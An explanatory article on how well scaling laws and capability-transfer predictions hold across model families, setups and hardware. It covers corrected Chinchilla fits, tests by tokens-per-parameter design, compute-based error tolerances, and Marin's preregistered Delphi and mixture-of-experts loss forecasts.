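# Testing scaling-law and capability-transfer predictions across developers and hardware

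## What is predicted, and what makes a test independent

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's performance from its size, training data and computing budget. Developers use such formulas to plan training runs that they can afford only once. They train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. Safety researchers want these curves too, because a reliable one would help them anticipate what a larger model can do before anyone trains it. A capability-transfer model, an umbrella term for several related methods, predicts performance on a task from training loss or from performance on other tasks.

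Most of these formulas come from a single team's models, trained in one way on one kind of hardware. Whether a formula holds elsewhere depends on what it predicts and how much the test case differs from the cases used to fit it.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Its training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token, and a loss of 1.97 to about 14%. N stands for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For transformers, the usual architecture of language models,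 a simple approximation links them:

C = 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token during training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checked the approximation against a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

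The same paper proposed the form of law that much later work has adopted:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text, which remains at any scale. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together, the two terms make up the reducible loss.

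The values that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for this formula were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published figure and traced the fault to two causes. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their corrected law is

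L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with one billion parameters (N) trained on 20 billion tokens (D) has a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and uses 6 × 10^9 × 2×10^10 = 1.2×10^20 FLOP of compute. N^0.3478 is 10^(9 × 0.3478), or about 1,350, so the size term is 482.01/1,350 = 0.357. D^0.3658 is 10^(10.301 × 0.3658), or about 5,863, so the data term is 0.356. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530.

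The original constants, unrounded, give 2.531 for the same model, although their B is 411 instead of 2,085, because their lower β and lower E compensate at this scale. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 4,900 times the compute, the corrected law gives 1.974 and the original gives 1.921. That gap is a third of the reducible loss that remains at this size under the corrected law. Two fits to largely the same data can therefore agree almost perfectly within the range of the data and diverge beyond it.

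### From compute to task scores

Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula lets it predict loss from compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. For a fixed C, a small model has a higher loss because of its size, and a large one because it sees too few tokens. The best N lies between them and grows as C^(β/(α+β)). (Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed sharply with an earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide compute between N and D.) If every model uses the best division, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β). With the corrected values, that exponent is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the reducible loss to about two thirds of its previous value.

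Most people care about loss only as a guide to what a model can do, but the relationship between loss and task score is much less regular. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the smooth fall of loss with the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

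One response is to skip the loss and predict the score directly from compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Delphi, an open series of models trained with 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model scored 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the models with at most 10^20 FLOP underestimated that score by 13 percentage points, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. The smaller models had scored close to zero, so the curve had almost no slope to extrapolate. The team then had a stronger model with access to the solution steer the answers to varying degrees. With this help, even weak models scored above zero, and a joint fit over compute and the amount of help predicted the largest model's unaided score to within 3 points.

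The remaining link is from performance on some tasks to performance on others. *Sloth* (2024) estimates a large model's benchmark scores from those of smaller models in its family. It shares some fitted parameters across families and benchmarks, so results on one benchmark inform the estimate for another.

All the predictions of task scores face a difficulty that loss does not pose. Accuracy cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, and a straight line in the logarithm of compute will eventually do both. The usual remedy is to work with the log-odds of the score p:

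log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, with 10% and 1% at the matching negative values. The scale is unbounded, so a straight line on it never predicts a score below 0% or above 100%. Converting the line z = a + b·log C back to a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 73% but only from 90% to 96%. In log-odds, GPT-3's addition scores are below −4.6, then −2.4, then 1.4, and the rise looks much less abrupt than it does in the raw percentages.

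The plain curve assumes that very small models score 0% and very large ones 100%, but either assumption can be wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. A benchmark with some wrong answer keys has a ceiling below 100%. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore use a version of the curve with a fitted floor and ceiling. This version has more values to estimate, and results from small models provide little information about the ceiling because they are so far below it.

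### Three tests of rising difficulty

A held-out test compares a prediction with results that were not used to fit it. The held-out case may be very similar to the cases used for fitting or very different from them. The setup of a training run is everything about it except N and D: the data, architecture, optimiser, tuning, software and hardware. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same setup.

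In an interpolation test, the held-out model's N and D lie inside the fitted range. The test can reveal a badly chosen curve, but both sets of constants above would pass it at one billion parameters.

A scale-up test checks predictions for a larger model while keeping the setup the same. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, applied it to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, using that team's own data. When fitted to all the runs, the formula described them well, including the largest. It did visibly worse when it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute and tested on the rest. The largest held-out run used 50 times the compute of the largest fitted run. In new runs with models of up to 2 billion parameters, the formula's predictions held up at 20-fold extrapolation and deteriorated quickly from about 100-fold. Li and Maddison's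 own law, which also accounts for batch size (the amount of data processed between updates), matched its training runs less closely than the older formula, with an error of 2.8 against 0.8 in the paper's units. But on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute, its error was 2.5 against the older formula's 9.0, so choosing between the two laws by closeness of fit would have favored the one that extrapolates worse.

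The best-known scale-up test is Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher's compute would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size with four times the data. The 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test this beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher across a wide range of tasks. The result supports their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data more than it supports any particular loss value. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser, which did better than Gopher's in the team's smaller trials, so some of the margin may be due to the optimiser.

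A new-setup test changes something other than scale. It is harder than a test within one model family, where small and large models share the same data and tuning choices, and the fitted constants absorb the effect of both. A law can therefore correctly predict the next larger model in the family without showing how much the law depends on that team's methods. Only a test in a different setup can show this, so this is the kind of independence that matters for predictions across developers and hardware.

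Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, ran such a test on models that forecast time series. They left out all five models of one family, Toto 2.0, fitted their law to 16 others and predicted the family's error relative to a simple seasonal forecast. Averaged over five forecast lengths, the predictions were off by 1.09% and 1.50% at two input lengths. On the 150 separate points, they were off by an average of 11.53%, only slightly more than the 10.13% on the data used to fit the law.

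In the version of the law fitted to all 21 models, the predicted error is only about 9% lower for the largest Toto model than for the smallest, although the largest is about 625 times the size. Missing by 1% to 1.5% is small compared with that difference, but not negligible. The form of the law also came from comparisons that included Toto, so this tests the fitted values more than the formula.

### Form, exponents and constants

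A scaling law can carry over to a new setup in three ways. The form may carry over, so that the same equation fits after all its values are re-estimated. The exponents may carry over too, so that each doubling of model size or data shrinks the corresponding loss term by the same proportion. The constants E, A and B may also stay the same, in which case the old law predicts the new model's loss without any new training. How many training runs a new developer needs depends on how much of the law carries over.

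The form of the equation also fits another kind of language model fairly well. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing token by token. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary models, but the best use of a given budget required 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule and a correspondingly smaller network. When the same method was used on two different datasets, the best size grew with compute at almost the same rate (exponents of 0.49 and 0.50). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues put the best size at 40 billion parameters on one of these datasets and 73 billion on the other. That gap may not be due to the data, because the two figures come from different estimation methods, and the lower one comes from the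 fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later found faulty.

The broadest comparison is *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024), which collected results for 485 models in more than 40 families. All five fitted values often differed dramatically between families. Yet when A and α were taken from earlier work and the rest were estimated from the new family, a single training run was sometimes enough. For OLMo, an open model series, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For Meta's OPT series, the same method's prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when it started from 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% when it started from 30 billion. The error from borrowed values can evidently grow from acceptable to very large as the extrapolation gets longer.

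*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) shows the distinction in a different quantity, the error of safety probes. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags, for example, a false statement or a harmful request. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a million labelled examples, the error fell with model size N, in billions of parameters, as A·N^(−α). The fits for telling true statements from false ones are as follows.

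| Family | Sizes | Largest ÷ smallest | A | α | Error multiplier per doubling of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 |

The law has the same form in every family, and no model lies more than 0.018 from its family's line. But the rates differ, and so do the forecasts. Three doublings of size cut the error by more than half at Qwen3.5's rate and by a fifth at Ministral-3's. Applying Qwen3.5's law to a Ministral-3 model with 14 billion parameters would predict an error of 0.046, while Ministral-3's own line gives 0.081. A new setup can also come from the same developer. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 are both from Alibaba, and their rates differ clearly.

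OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and a straight line passes through any two points, so that family cannot test the form of the law. Wu and Wei also refitted the law to small sets of Qwen2.5 models adjacent in size. Sets of three gave values of α from 0.10 to 0.28, and the estimate settled only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Ministral-3's α of 0.104 falls just inside that spread, so its shallow slope may partly reflect its narrow range of sizes. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 fall outside the spread for comparable Qwen2.5 sets, so those differences look real.

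When fitted to at least three of a family's smaller models, the law predicted the error of the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest of those models. These are all scale-up tests, because Wu and Wei fitted each family's constants to that family's own models and did not use them to forecast another family's errors.

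## Fitting a prediction and fixing it before the test

A forecast is a fair test of a scaling law only if the team that made it could not adjust it after seeing the result. Teams can guard against this by preregistering the forecast, which means publishing the prediction and the rule for judging it before the result exists. How much a preregistered forecast can show depends on choices the team makes before publishing: which small models to train, how to fit the law, how much uncertainty to report, which simpler method the forecast has to beat and how large an error to accept.

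### Choosing the training runs

The small models have to cover a wide range of compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive companion to the Delphi models, fits a law for the loss on mathematical text to runs of 3×10^18 to 3×10^20 FLOP and compares its predictions with runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Removing the largest fitted runs makes the predictions worse, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

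The small models also have to differ in tokens per parameter, and here many teams economise. Hoffmann and colleagues found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a budget, so later teams have often trained every small model at that ratio or at some other single one. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that a sensible ratio for training one model is a bad design for fitting a law. If every run has D = kN, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes

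L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

The exponents α and β are usually close. If they are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs now determine only the sum A + B/k^α, not A and B separately. For example, if both exponents are 0.35, a law with A = 480 and B = 2,000 and one with A = 830 and B = 1,000 both give a reducible loss of 0.836 for a model with one billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and they agree just as closely at every other size. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first gives 0.561 for the same model and the second gives 0.698. Further runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not reveal this difference, no matter how many there were.

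Real exponents differ slightly, so runs at a single ratio do give a little information about the split. Kricheli and colleagues measure how little with a condition number, which compares the combination of A and B that the data determine best with the one they determine worst. At a condition number of 100, the standard error of the worst combination is ten times that of the best. For runs at one ratio, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, which are 0.06 apart. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues are only 0.018 apart, which by this rule makes the condition number about ten times larger.

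The remedy is to train at well-separated ratios, and a team can check its plan before it trains anything. For each planned ratio k, it computes x = k^(−β), using a published value of β. With equal weight on each ratio, the plan passes if

variance of x ≥ (1 + mean of x²)²/κ

where κ is the highest condition number the team will accept. Take β = 0.28 and κ = 100. A ratio of 20 gives x = 0.432, and a ratio of 200 gives x = 0.227. The variance of two numbers is the square of half their difference, here 0.0105. The mean of x² is 0.119, so the threshold is 1.119²/100 = 0.0125, and the plan narrowly fails. Ratios of 5 and 500 pass easily. The same quantities also give the approximate condition number of each plan:

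| Tokens per parameter | Variance of x | Threshold | Approximate condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 0 | 0.0141 | unbounded |
| 20, 40, 100, 200 | 0.0061 | 0.0123 | 199 |
| 20, 200 | 0.0105 | 0.0125 | 117 |
| 5, 500 | 0.0533 | 0.0148 | 26 |

The four-ratio plan used for one set of OLMo models does worse than its two end ratios alone. The middle ratios lower the variance because they are less useful than the extremes for distinguishing A from B. They may still be worth including, since a run in the middle can show that the formula has the wrong shape.

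The inequality is only a preliminary check because it relies on an approximation for nearly equal exponents. Across 432 two-ratio designs, the exact condition number was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the approximate one, so a plan as close to the threshold as 20 and 200 needs the exact calculation. Of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues could reconstruct, 11 pass and 13 fail. Most of the failures miss the target by less than a factor of four, which leaves the split between A and B weakly determined but does not make the fit useless. Passing does not guarantee that all the constants are well determined.

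Kricheli and colleagues tested how much the choice of ratios matters in practice by training about 1,900 models on five text collections and fitting four laws to them. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs in which the ratios varied freely predicted held-out models better than designs that used the same ratios for every model size. The same-ratio designs had 12 ratios, so the figure does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using only one. The models had between 5 million and 77 million parameters, shared one architecture and training recipe, and were trained on English text. The algebra applies at any size, but the percentage could be different for models hundreds of times larger.

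This problem doesn't affect forecasts by a team that always trains at 20 tokens per parameter, because they need only the sum, which the runs do determine. It matters when someone applies the law to another developer's models. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller network on far more text to make it cheaper to run, and at those higher ratios of tokens to parameters, the prediction depends on the split between A and B.

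### Fitting the law and stating an interval

Fitting means searching for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The usual procedure, also from Hoffmann and colleagues, compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and scores the difference with the Huber loss. This measure squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits how much one failed run can change the fit. The search starts from many initial values because a bad start can lead to a poor solution. It also has to run until it converges, because stopping early can give wrong constants, as happened with Chinchilla.

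The team has to choose the formula as well as its constants. A straight line through the logarithms of loss and compute sets no lower limit on loss, so it eventually predicts losses that are too low. Li and Maddison found that closeness of fit is a poor guide to which formula to choose. It is better to set aside the largest of the small runs, fit each candidate formula to the rest, and keep the formula that best predicts the runs set aside. The team has to do all of this before the large run starts.

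Individual constants can remain very uncertain even when the forecast is good. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) fitted the formula to models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They used 136 points with at most 3×10^18 FLOP and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. When they refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of the points, the central 80% of the estimates for α ran from 0.14 to 0.29. Moving the floor E anywhere between 0 and about 0.2 made almost no difference to the quality of the fit. Yet all five predictions were within 0.66% of the measured losses.

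Errors in the fitted constants largely cancel in the forecast, so the team has to calculate the forecast's interval from the spread of repeated forecasts. It can refit the law to many random subsets of its runs, predict the large model's loss from each refit and report the range that contains the middle 80% of the predictions. It should widen that range by the seed variation, which is the spread of results when the same run is repeated with a different random starting point or data order.

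Even then the interval will probably be too narrow, because every subset comes from the same small runs, which can't show whether the formula fails at larger scale. *Meta Models* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. It used Delphi's small runs to train a statistical model that corrects the errors of a standard scaling law. When the method predicted the results at each compute budget in the small runs from those at the others, the average error was 0.0044. Its error on the largest Delphi run was 0.032, about seven times as large.

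A single run is also weak evidence of whether intervals have the right width. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 forecast the later losses of a very small training run from its first fifth and a description of the setup. All eight losses fell inside the model's 80% intervals. Well-calibrated intervals would produce this result 17% of the time even if the eight losses were independent, and losses from one run are not. Intervals that were far too wide would produce it too. Distinguishing well-calibrated intervals from overly wide ones takes many forecasts of different runs.

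### Naming a baseline

A forecast's error is meaningful only when compared with the error of a simpler method. In the same example, Claude's average error was 0.045, while a forecast that just repeated the last observed loss had an error of 1.24. That baseline is easy to beat one fifth of the way through a run, when the loss is still falling fast. A more informative baseline is Claude's own forecast from the loss curve alone, without the description of the setup. That forecast had an error of 0.58, so most of Claude's remaining advantage came from the description.

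*DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) is the standard warning about weak baselines. The project trained models on 25 datasets to find out how well small experiments identify the best data for a larger model. One simple method is to train a model of one small size on each dataset and assume that the ranking will hold at the larger size. With 150-million-parameter models, this method picked the better of two datasets for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. None of the eight kinds of scaling law the project tried gave better decisions for the same compute.

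Kricheli and colleagues cite this result alongside their argument about ratios, because DataDecide trained at 100 tokens per parameter throughout. But its target models had the same ratio, so confusion between A and B can hardly explain the failure. The reason is more probably that ranking datasets with a scaling law is harder than predicting a loss. Each dataset needs its own extrapolation, and small errors in two extrapolations can easily reverse the order of nearly equal datasets. The single-size method doesn't extrapolate, so it avoids that source of noise.

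For a forecast of one large model's loss, suitable baselines are a straight line through the two largest small runs and an ordinary fit of the Hoffmann et al. formula. If a more elaborate law cannot beat both, its accuracy may only mean that the loss was easy to predict. The team must also name the baselines in advance, because otherwise it could pick ones that did badly after seeing the results.

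### Setting the tolerance in compute

Most teams report a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss. Almost any law looks good by this measure, because much of the total is the floor E, which any law fitted to the small runs will roughly reproduce. The large run tests only the prediction of the reducible part, which is the loss above E.

A compute factor gives a more honest scale. It is the multiple of training compute that would produce the same change in performance as the error does. If the reducible loss R falls as C^(−γ), an error of δ corresponds to

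compute factor = ((R + δ)/R)^(1/γ)

An illustrative model has a loss of 2.25, of which 0.4 is reducible, and γ is 0.15. A forecast that is 0.0045 too low is off by 0.2% of the total loss and 1.1% of the reducible loss. The compute factor is (0.4045/0.4)^(1/0.15) = 1.08, so the model would need about 8% more compute to reach the forecast loss.

The same percentage error in loss corresponds to a larger difference in compute for models closer to the irreducible loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. For that model, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to about 15% of compute.

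The jet models of Uslu and colleagues are a more extreme case. The measured losses of the five held-out models ran from 0.786 for the smallest to 0.758 for the largest, a range of only 3.5% across a 24-fold difference in compute. The largest error, 0.66%, was on the smallest model, which has 16 million parameters. Its measured loss is what the fitted law predicts for a model with only 10 million parameters trained on the same amount of data. The error on the largest model was only 0.22%, but its measured loss is still what the law predicts for a model about a quarter smaller. All five models were trained on the same amount of data, so these differences in size are also differences in compute.

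Choshen and colleagues concluded that an error of about 4% is generally close to the best a forecaster can expect, given how much losses vary between seeds. They considered errors of up to 20% still useful for some decisions. Errors of this size may be acceptable when choosing between very different designs, but they are far too large for a forecast of one large run. In the illustrative case, an error of 4% corresponds to an almost fourfold difference in compute, and an error of 20% to a difference of about 150 times.

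It is better to set the tolerance from the decision that depends on the forecast. Suppose a team would change its plans if the model needed 20% more compute than expected. In the illustrative case, a compute factor of 1.2 corresponds to a loss difference of 0.011, or 0.5% of the total loss, so that is the largest error the team can accept. If changing the seed alone moves the loss by more than this, one run is not enough, and the team has to train several or accept a wider tolerance. Since the conversion depends on the estimate of E, the team should also publish the values of R and γ that it used.

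### Publishing the forecast

The public record should be specific enough for two independent readers to reach the same verdict. It has to fix N and D, the data mixture, the code version and the text on which the team will measure the loss. It also has to include the forecast and its interval, the baseline and the tolerance. It should state how many runs will count, because a team that trains three models and reports only the best one gives itself extra chances to succeed.

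*ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, froze the coefficients of its scaling law after a series of runs with up to 10^20 FLOP, then trained larger models with the same setup and measured them on the same validation text. Freezing the coefficients prevents the team from quietly refitting the law, but outsiders can check this only if the coefficients were published before the test. Ruan and colleagues took this further step for benchmark scores, publishing their predictions for models that did not yet exist.

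A large run may not go to plan, so the record also needs a rule about changes, written in advance. The rule can list the changes that void a forecast and require a new one for the altered run. Marin, a project to develop language models in public that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford University in 2024, had to make major changes while training an early model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes how the team started the 32-billion-parameter model with hastily chosen settings on a mix of borrowed chips. The loss began to spike during training, and the team had to alter the network and move the run to other hardware before it could finish. If there had been a forecast for the original plan, nobody could have said whether the final loss confirmed it.

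### The Delphi forecast

Marin's later runs are the most open examples of the whole procedure. For each large run, the team publicly posts the architecture, data and predicted loss on GitHub and shows the training curves live. The first such test used the Delphi models, which Marin trained on Google's TPU chips.

Delphi starts from a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete list of training settings. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, explains the recipe. Every model uses the same architecture, which follows Alibaba's Qwen3, and trains on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The optimiser keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its initial value, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. A formula reduces the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, when training is longer. It includes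 the factor (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, trained on 628 billion tokens, this factor is 0.19. Because the recipe determines the settings, the forecast could refer to one fully specified run, and nobody had to tune them again at a scale where tuning is too expensive.

The team fitted its law to 81 runs. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which reused the data, the runs used seven compute budgets between 3.28×10^18 and 3.64×10^20 FLOP. The team trained models of different sizes at each budget, so the number of tokens per parameter also varied, which avoids the single-ratio problem. One model near the top of the compute range has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on only 7 billion tokens, or about 1 token per parameter. The largest model in the series was trained on 25 tokens per parameter.

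Seven more runs were held out for the test. Three used 10^21 FLOP and three used 10^22, each with a different seed, and the last used 10^23. According to Marin, that last model has 25 billion parameters. It took about 275 times as much compute as the largest fitted run (the project rounds this to 300). The preregistered forecast of its final loss was within 0.2% of the actual value.

Marin describes the forecast as using 300 times less compute than the final run, but this can only refer to the largest single run in the fit. If the 81 runs were spread evenly over the seven budgets, the top budget would have had 11 or 12 of them. Together, those would have used about 4% of the final model's compute, which is still little for a forecast of this quality.

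The reanalysis in *Meta Models* puts the 0.2% in context. It measured the loss on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources, and compared several methods on all seven held-out runs:

| Method | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Scaling law with a learned correction | 0.0093 |
| Delphi team's forecast | 0.0182 |
| Standard Chinchilla fit | 0.149 |

The team's forecast beat the obvious baseline by a factor of eight, so it did not succeed only because the loss was easy to predict. However, the average error of 0.0182 is several times larger than 0.2% of any plausible loss for these models. If the two figures refer to the same forecast and the same measure of loss, the team missed the six smaller held-out runs by about 0.02 on average and did best on the largest. A very small error on one run can be partly luck, so the average over all seven is a better guide to how the method will do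 next time.

The learned correction has the lowest average error, but it was off by 0.032 on the largest run, where the Delphi team's own forecast did much better. It also came after the results were public, so its designers, unlike the Delphi team, could see how other methods had done before committing to a prediction.

Marin also forecast benchmark scores. It first predicted a graded measure of performance from compute. For a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, this measure is the probability the model assigns to each option. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, it is how well the model predicts the text of a correct answer. These measures improve smoothly even in small models, whereas the ordinary scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP. Marin then converted the graded measure into a score with an S-shaped curve. This avoids the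 problem that van Adrichem and colleagues met when they fitted a curve directly to these models' GSM8K scores.

The 0.2% applies only to the loss. For the benchmark forecast, Marin fitted the S-shaped curve to other developers' models, because its own small models scored too low to show the curve's shape. The forecast therefore also assumes that the graded measure relates to the share of correct answers in the same way for Delphi models as for those other models.

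The loss forecast, by contrast, used nothing from outside Delphi, which makes Delphi an unusually long and well-documented scale-up test. It does not measure how far off the law would be for a developer who filtered the text differently or used a different optimiser, because none of the 88 runs varied either.

### The mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin's next forecast was for a different kind of network, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any one token, and its compute budget was again about 10^23 FLOP. Before launch, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252, according to Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*.

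Hall reports that the run landed within 1% of this prediction, which puts the final loss between 2.229 and 2.275. It is less certain whether the loss was above or below the prediction. An automatically written caption on a repost of Liang's announcement says the model beat the forecast, but that is weak evidence. The direction matters because, with the illustrative values used above, a 1% error in loss corresponds to a difference of about 45% in compute, compared with 8% for the Delphi error. If the loss was 1% above the prediction, the team got the result it could have expected from a run with about two thirds as much compute.

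*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) adds a second case, Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, that also finished within 1% of its target. The two models' training losses are not directly comparable because Snowball's data contained more code, which lowers the loss because it is easier to predict than ordinary prose. A forecast of training loss therefore holds only for one data mixture, and comparing models requires measuring their loss on the same fixed text, such as Paloma.

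Dial thinks a public forecast means something only if the Marin team has put effort into tuning it and picks an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. For the project's largest model, he gave weight to staying close to the two earlier designs, because their record of stable training would not have carried over to a very different one. This is sound engineering when a run takes months, but it means that Marin's forecasting record describes designs selected for being predictable. A developer whose design is less conventional should expect larger errors, and a scaling law does not apply to a run that becomes unstable.

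The largest forecast so far is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena, the non-profit that now employs Marin's engineers, publicly predicted the model's Paloma result in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), based on runs 300 times smaller. It called the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. In early September 2026, a few weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was matching its predictions. Training ended on 5 November, after the team updated the data mixture and twice extended the length of text the model reads at once.

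A lower bound is a much weaker test than a forecast that can fail in both directions. If the model does better than predicted, the improvements may have worked as intended, or the law may already have been too pessimistic, and the team cannot tell which from the final loss. The team could keep the test two-sided by using small runs to estimate how much each change should help, then registering a new forecast at each change. The move from Google's chips to Nvidia's before this run is another difference from the earlier models, though the new small runs may already reflect part of its effect.

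The number of tokens per parameter also varied widely among the four large models, even within one project. Counting only active parameters, the 129-billion-parameter model had about 60 tokens per parameter, the 535-billion-parameter model about 780 and Snowball about 5,000, compared with 25 for Delphi's largest. A law fitted at 20 tokens per parameter would have given almost no reliable predictions about Snowball.

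Even a well-designed scaling law for Delphi would not have covered the models that followed. According to Hall, the first large mixture-of-experts recipe had a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over Delphi's, and the team achieved 3.6 times on its chips. If the theoretical figure is a reduction in training compute, Delphi's law, which was accurate to 0.2% for its own recipe, would have predicted that the new recipe needed almost seven times as much compute to reach a given loss as it really did.

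## Why different teams fit different laws

Every Delphi run followed the same recipe. When teams with different recipes each fit a law to their own models, the laws often disagree. The models may really learn at different rates, or the teams may have counted, tuned or fitted differently. The best-known disagreement, between laws from 2020 and 2022, came mostly from counting and tuning, and newer research suggests that some current disagreements have the same causes.

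### Two rules for one budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both asked how large a model to train on a given compute budget. Both fitted a power law, N ∝ C^a, where N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute. Since C = 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, the best D grows as C^(1−a). The 2020 team estimated a at 0.73 and recommended training very large models on relatively little text. The 2022 team estimated it at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, the 2020 estimate gives a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much text, while the 2022 estimate multiplies both by 3.2.

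The figure of 0.73 already includes a correction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, give both versions of the 2020 rule:

direct fit: N = 1.6×10^9 × (C/8.64×10^19)^0.88

adjusted for batch size: N = 1.3×10^9 × (C/8.64×10^19)^0.73

The adjustment estimates how much compute the same results would have taken with smaller batches. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.88×10^23 FLOP, the rules give very different advice:

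| Rule | a | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, direct fit | 0.88 | 3.8 trillion | 26 billion | 0.007 |
| 2020, adjusted | 0.73 | 820 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| 2022 | 0.50 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The conflict is much smaller at compute budgets closer to those of the 2020 experiments. At 8.64×10^19 FLOP, the adjusted rule gives 1.3 billion parameters, and 20 tokens per parameter gives 850 million. The gap grows from a factor of 1.5 to 12 as compute increases roughly 7,000-fold.

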